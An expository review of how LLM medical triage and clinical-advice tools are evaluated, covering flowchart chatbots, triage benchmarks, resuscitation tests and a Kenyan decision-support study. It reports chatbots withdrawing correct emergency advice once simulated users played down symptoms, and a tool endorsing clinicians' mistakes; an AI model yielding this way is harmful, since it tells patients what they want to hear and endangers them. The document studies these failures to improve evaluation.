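A triage protocol works much like a troubleshooting flowchart. Each answer about symptoms leads to another question or to advice such as "call an ambulance" or "see a doctor this week". The same measures apply, but the harm depends more on which kind of error is made. Telling someone with a heart attack to rest can kill them, which is far worse than sending someone with indigestion to hospital for an evening. The patient usually answers the questions, and may be frightened, vague or hoping to hear that nothing is wrong.

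### Choosing a flowchart and moving through it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot called TriageMD based on 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. GPT-4o mini chooses a chart from the patient's age, sex and opening complaint. It then reads the patient's reply to each yes-or-no question, and the system moves on only if the model finds a definite yes or no.

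The researchers tested these two tasks separately. Four other models played the patients, and each wrote 20 opening complaints for every chart. TriageMD picked the right chart for 84.66% of the complaints. A similarity search, the first stage of the same process, ranked the right chart among its top three for 95.29%. Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients those three charts as well as the recommended one, but the higher figure doesn't measure whether patients would pick the right chart from the list.

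Choosing the wrong chart can make every later step inappropriate for the patient. In one test, a 12-year-old girl described an uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, and TriageMD chose the chart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain. If it had then followed every arrow correctly, a scorer that used the chosen chart as the reference would have given it full marks. Other mix-ups are probably harmless. For a boy with wheezing, TriageMD chose the chart for difficulty breathing, which may well lead to the same advice.

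The test of movement through the charts used replies to their questions, 37,200 written by each of the four models. The table shows the results for four kinds of reply to questions such as "Are you more than three months pregnant?"

| Kind of reply | Example | Moved on correctly | Stayed to check | Moved on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | "Nope." | 96.88% | 1.23% | 1.89% |
| Descriptive | "No, I just had a test recently, and it's negative." | 96.85% | 2.79% | 0.35% |
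| Weak | "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible" | 23.49% | 76.19% | 0.31% |
| Uncertain | "I'm not sure. I haven't checked yet." | Not applicable | 99.53% | 0.47% |

The fifth kind was off-topic, such as a remark about tidying a closet. TriageMD recognized 98.26% of these, and its average accuracy over all five kinds was 99.10%.

That average counts every outcome as acceptable except the one Liu and colleagues call "certain and incorrect". If the model misreads a reply but marks it as uncertain, the system stays at the same question and asks the patient to confirm, so the patient can correct the mistake. If the model misreads a reply and marks it as certain, the system takes the wrong branch and cannot detect the error or go back.

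The rule makes sense for safety, but it doesn't penalize staying put. A system that marked every reply as uncertain would score perfectly on the four kinds in the table and never give any advice. Repeating a question also takes time that a stroke patient doesn't have, so a team should report how often the system stays put as well as how often it goes wrong. The rule also weights a false "no" about chest pain the same as a false "yes", although only the false "no" is likely to keep the patient at home.

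Each test behind the 99.10% consisted of one question and one reply, so the figure doesn't describe a whole conversation either. If a patient has to answer five questions and each reading independently has a 0.9% chance of a serious error, all five are acceptable in 95.6% of conversations. Multiplying by the 84.66% chance of starting on the right chart gives 81%. The true figure could be higher, since some wrong charts lead to the right advice. It could also be lower, because real patients change their minds, answer two questions at once or refer back to something they said earlier, which none of the test replies did.

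### Three ways to score triage

Three projects score more of the encounter than a single reply. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can book appointments and request prescriptions for a simulated patient. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tests WhatsApp chatbots for a hearing programme in South Africa, a diabetes service in Kenya and a breathing programme in India. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes the SAFE-Triage framework and uses it to compare two emergency triage tools.

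| | Vatanparvar and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues | Heerschap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,200 conversations per model, with tool calls | Conversations of up to 10 turns | 40 detailed cases, and urgency levels for 10,030 hospital visits |
| Standard | 102 criteria in six dimensions, the same for every conversation | Separate criteria for each chatbot, set by local experts | 13 general dimensions, and the urgency level that the hospital recorded |
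| Scale | 1 to 5, with critical failures fixed at 1 | Pass or fail on each dimension | 1 to 6, with errors in urgency counted by direction |
| Main scorer | Two language models | One language model, with expert review | Clinicians, compared with models and automatic measures |

PatientAgentBench evaluates agents on dimensions including task completion, clinical safety and triage quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on task completion in nearly every conversation but on triage quality in only 36%. Agents often carried out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without first asking how serious the symptoms were. Across ten models, the pass rate for triage ranged from 32% to 88%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

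Some omissions fix the safety score at 1, including not giving a suicidal patient a crisis helpline. This omission caused nearly all of the rare outright safety failures among the leading models.

The floor of 1 applies only to the safety score. The overall score is a weighted average in which safety has a weight of 2.0 out of 8.3, so a conversation with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else still gets 4.04. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore warn against using the overall score as a safety test. Averaging the judges' scores also weakens the floor, since a 1 from one judge and a 5 from the other average to 3, which is a pass.

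The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also took the top two places among the tested models. Judges tend to favour their own answers, so the order at the top is weak evidence, although self-preference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points in triage. Licensed clinicians scored 75 of the conversations without seeing the judges' scores, and their averages were within one point of the judges' on 79–93% of them, depending on the dimension. That is a fairly loose standard, because one point can separate a fail (2) from a pass (3).

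General criteria make it easy to add new scenarios, but they can't show whether an agent followed a particular clinic's protocol. A clinic that requires a nurse to call about any fever in a newborn has to add that rule to the criteria.

### Agents that withdraw correct advice

Experts working with Mittal and colleagues wrote local rules of this kind for each chatbot. The simulated users then tried to talk the chatbots out of correct advice. In one conversation with the Kenyan chatbot, a user who was 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this can be normal and dropped the warning.

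The agent started on the correct emergency branch, then switched to a wrong one. Nothing the user said justified the switch, because a few small movements don't rule out the danger. A test that ended with the agent's first reply would have missed the error. User ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because people who play down a symptom usually want the answer they then get.

In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept the warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After several rounds of changes, versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, Google's medical model, kept it in every such scenario. The before-and-after figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers added scenarios between rounds and a memory fault had let details from one simulated patient carry over to the next.

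Some of these failures came from the software around the model. In one case, the Kenyan chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, and the program closed the session when the user replied politely. The transcript looks the same whether the model or the program ended the conversation, so the researchers had to inspect the program's recorded actions to find the cause.

An agent can refuse to back down and still give advice that is too weak. After the changes, a simulated parent in South Africa described signs of meningitis in a child and asked seven times for permission to wait until morning. The agent refused each time, but never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon". It would pass a rubric that checked only whether it backed down. In another case, the evaluation team thought the advice about vaginal bleeding was one level too low, while the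 clinic's lead called it a miss.

### Counting under-triage separately

Heerschap and colleagues measure how far each recommendation is from the right level of urgency, and in which direction. They use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Under-triage means assigning too little urgency, and over-triage means assigning too much.

In the first of the two tools, GPT-5.2 does the whole job from a prompt. In the second, a statistical model sets the urgency, fixed rules determine the yes-or-no questions, and a language model only writes the text. The first three rows below come from the 10,030 hospital visits, and the last row comes from running each of the 40 cases 20 times.

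| | Prompted tool | Rule-structured tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same urgency as the hospital | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Average share of runs giving the case's most common level | 85% | 100% |

The tools over-triaged at nearly the same rate, so almost all the difference in accuracy came from under-triage, the more dangerous error. For patients the hospital had placed at level 1, the prompted tool chose a less urgent level 67.1% of the time and the rule-structured tool did so 85.1% of the time. The rule-structured tool was also perfectly repeatable, which shows that repeatability alone is weak evidence of correctness.

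These results don't show that rules make triage worse. The rule-structured tool recorded each symptom as a yes or a no, and counted any symptom missing from the patient's notes as a no. In the 40 cases, 78% of the simulated answers it received were negative, and there is no way to tell how many of those meant "not recorded". A system like TriageMD, which stays at a question until it has a clear answer, handles missing information more safely. The two tools also used different language models for some of the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rules.

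The hospital's urgency levels are also an imperfect reference. Nurses assigned them after seeing the patient and measuring vital signs, which neither tool could do. All the patients were later admitted, and only 43 of the 10,030 visits were at the two least urgent levels, so the test can't show whether either tool would send people with minor complaints to hospital unnecessarily.

Heerschap and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to score the 40 cases on the same dimensions as the clinicians. Its scores correlated weakly with theirs, averaging about 0.19 for each tool. The correlation for the prompted tool may be low partly because clinicians gave it an average of 5.75 out of 6, which left little variation in their scores. When GPT-5.2 also saw reference answers that clinicians had written for the rule-structured tool, its correlation with clinicians on whether the recommendation was appropriate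 rose from 0.31 to 0.73. The correlation barely improved for brevity or fluency, where a reference answer is less relevant.

### Resuscitation

Published algorithms for cardiac arrest specify the steps, their order and the drug doses, which makes scoring easier. In *ChatGPT's Performance in Cardiac Arrest and Bradycardia Simulations*, Pham, Govender and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could follow two American Heart Association algorithms from memory in mid-2023, one for cardiac arrest and one for bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. A tester described the patient's condition, repeatedly asked for the next step, and marked each expected step right or wrong.

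Over 20 runs of each simulation, GPT-4 averaged 69% of the 39 steps for cardiac arrest and 43% of the 12 steps for bradycardia. Its failures included most of the types seen in repair.

| Failure | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Omission | It asked for a line into a vein or bone in only 2 of 20 cardiac arrests, but ordered epinephrine, which needs one, in 19. |
| Wrong order | About once every two runs, it called for oxygen or drugs before steps such as attaching a monitor or starting a line. |
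| Repetition | About once every two runs, it got stuck in a loop of checking the heart rhythm and resuming chest compressions. |
| Invented step | It added an infusion of isoproterenol, a drug that the algorithms don't include, about 0.3 times per run. |
| Wrong quantity | It gave the first dose of atropine as 0.5 mg instead of 1 mg in every bradycardia run. |

The scoring partly hides loops in which a model keeps repeating the same instructions, because some repetition is correct. Resuscitation alternates between compressions and rhythm checks, so 14 of the 39 expected steps are "continue CPR" or "perform a rhythm check". GPT-4 got 91% of those 14 steps right but only 56% of the other 25. A model that repeated only those two instructions could score up to 36% without ever using the defibrillator. Scoring the repeated steps separately would reveal such loops.

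The American Heart Association recommended 0.5 mg of atropine until it revised its guidelines in 2020, so GPT-4 was probably following the previous edition. When testers corrected it, GPT-4 acknowledged the right dose but then went back to the wrong one. The reference also didn't specify doses consistently. GPT-4 got no credit for the first dose of atropine but was right 95% of the time on the second, where the expected step was only "an additional dose".

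Step recall doesn't measure whether a model gives instructions one at a time, which matters because someone giving chest compressions can't easily scroll through a list. GPT-4 often listed several steps when the tester wanted one, and testers had to ask for one step at a time 3.6 times per cardiac arrest.

### First aid for children

In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, Kular and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 13 questions about basic life support for children, using each model on two devices. They compared the 52 responses with the American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines and found that only three responses (5.77%) conformed fully.

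| Verdict | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fully conformed | 3 |
| Superficial, meaning that it left out required detail | 31 |
| Inaccurate | 10 |
| "Hallucination", meaning content that the guidelines don't contain | 5 |
| Did not conform | 3 |

The answers outside the 5.77% were not necessarily dangerous. The questions were broad, such as a request for the complete algorithm for cardiac arrest in children, and an answer could fall short by leaving out how to set a hospital mattress. Most of the "hallucinations" were remarks about teamwork, communication or training, which are unhelpful in an emergency but won't hurt the child. "Hallucination" here means nearly what it does in summarization, where any unsupported addition counts.

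The inaccurate responses are more worrying. One gave an epinephrine dose 100 times too high. GPT-4o mini recommended 30 compressions to every two breaths for a pair of rescuers, when the guidelines call for 15. Thirty is correct for a lone rescuer, so the model followed the wrong branch of the procedure. Three responses gave the rescue breath rate for children that applied before the 2020 revision, the same kind of mistake as GPT-4's atropine dose.

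At least one verdict depended on who the user was. Kular and Kumar marked down a response that said to check for a pulse before starting CPR, because the guidelines tell members of the public not to. Health professionals do check for a pulse, but the question didn't say which group the user belonged to. A fair test has to state who the rescuer is, because that determines which steps apply.

A model can recognize an emergency without giving the right advice for handling it. In an earlier study cited by Kular and Kumar, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 94% of emergencies in children but advised calling emergency services in only 54% and gave correct first aid instructions in 45%. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to April 2024, includes a test in which Bing Chat left out key first aid steps for a heart attack in 25–45% of cases.

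All these results describe models that companies have since replaced several times. PatientAgentBench includes emergencies and models from 2026, the best of which passed its safety criteria in 97–99% of conversations. However, its criteria are the same for every conversation, so they don't check compression ratios or the order of steps in a resuscitation. The 39-step script would still be a useful test of a current model if the scorer also checked every dose and required vascular access before any drug that needs it.

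### Advice that agrees with guidelines and may still do harm

Advice to clinicians is harder to score because guidelines usually prescribe less than a resuscitation algorithm does. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya had built into their patient records. When a clinician pressed a button, GPT-4o commented on the notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

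| Finding | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Advice agreed or mostly agreed with local guidelines | 1,455 (99%) |
| Advice contained a hallucination | 50 (3.4%) |
| Advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |

Harmful advice usually agreed with the guidelines. Only 14 responses did not at least mostly agree with them, so even if all 14 were harmful, the other 101 of the 115 harmful responses did. By the same reasoning, at least 65 harmful responses contained no hallucination. Together, the two measures could have flagged at most 64 harmful responses, so a clinic that monitored only these two measures would have missed at least 51 (44%).

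Advice can agree with a guideline and still be dangerous. Advice that mostly agrees may include one bad recommendation among several good ones. A treatment may also be correct for the diagnosis in the notes when that diagnosis is wrong. About a third of the harmful responses omitted a critical possible diagnosis.

The 7.8% figure warrants as much caution as the 99% figure. Reviewers classed 37 of the harmful responses as major safety concerns and 78 as minor, but one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37. A later audit found that many of the major cases were judgement calls, and that most involved the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The notes clinicians wrote before consulting the model raised safety concerns in 37% of cases, so the tool may still have made care safer overall.

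The effect on patients also depends on which advice clinicians accept. At least part of the harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), while Agweyu and colleagues estimate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Grading the severity of errors in the model's output, as Asgari and colleagues did for clinical notes, can't capture this difference in acceptance.

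### What agreement with a guideline shows

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, compared guideline agreement with doctors' judgement more directly. Their system helps choose between high-flow oxygen through the nose and ventilation through a mask for intensive-care patients who are struggling to breathe. A statistical model produces an initial recommendation, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks it against clinical guidelines and the patient's notes and gives its own.

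Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases, which the researchers picked to be varied and challenging. The recommendation agreed with the guidelines in 19 cases (95%), but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 13 (65%). With so few cases, the 65% could easily be off by 15 or 20 points in either direction.

Part of this gap arises because the system's recommendations matched the conditions for starting a treatment but overlooked some of the conditions that forbid it. Reviewers objected that it had missed reasons not to use a mask, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right-sided heart failure. The prompt didn't emphasize such contraindications, partly because someone often has to check for them at the bedside.

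The rest of the gap reflects disagreement among the physicians. Individually, they agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the 20 recommendations, and in several cases either treatment could have been acceptable. A model can't agree with all three physicians when they would treat the same patient differently, so the 65% isn't a reliable measure of error either.

Someone who trusts guidelines could reply that they were never meant to replace judgement. Guidelines can't describe every patient, and doctors are expected to depart from the usual recommendation when there is good reason. On this view, a doctor who withholds the mask from a patient who is vomiting blood is following the guideline properly, and the reviewers should not have counted a recommendation to use the mask as agreement with it.

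This reply is a good reason to put exceptions into the reference, but it doesn't make the 95% or the 99% evidence of safety. When a guideline leaves more to judgement, more recommendations agree with it, and we learn less about any one of them from that agreement. If a guideline accepts either treatment, a model that chose between them at random would agree with it every time. High agreement is informative where the guideline is specific, as with a drug dose or a list of symptoms that require an ambulance.

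Patient outcomes would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret without a trial. In 1,261 past cases, patients were less likely to need a ventilator later if they had received the treatment that Lu and colleagues' system recommended. For example, when the system recommended nasal oxygen, 24% of the patients who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 53% of those who received the mask. But the mask group contained only 17 people, and doctors may have chosen the mask because these patients were already sicker.

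A scorer can get more out of a guideline by asking narrower questions than whether the advice agrees with it:

- Do the facts in the record support the diagnosis that the advice assumes?
- Does the advice mention every contraindication that the guideline lists, and does anyone still need to check for one?
- Where the guideline leaves a choice, does the model present it as a choice?

If the record doesn't show whether a patient is confused or vomiting, a faithful answer is "use the mask if the patient is alert and not vomiting", because "use the mask" alone goes further than the facts allow. Lu and colleagues plan for clinicians using the system to go through a list of contraindications at the bedside. A scorer could then treat that check as a required step and count a recommendation to start the mask without it as an omission.
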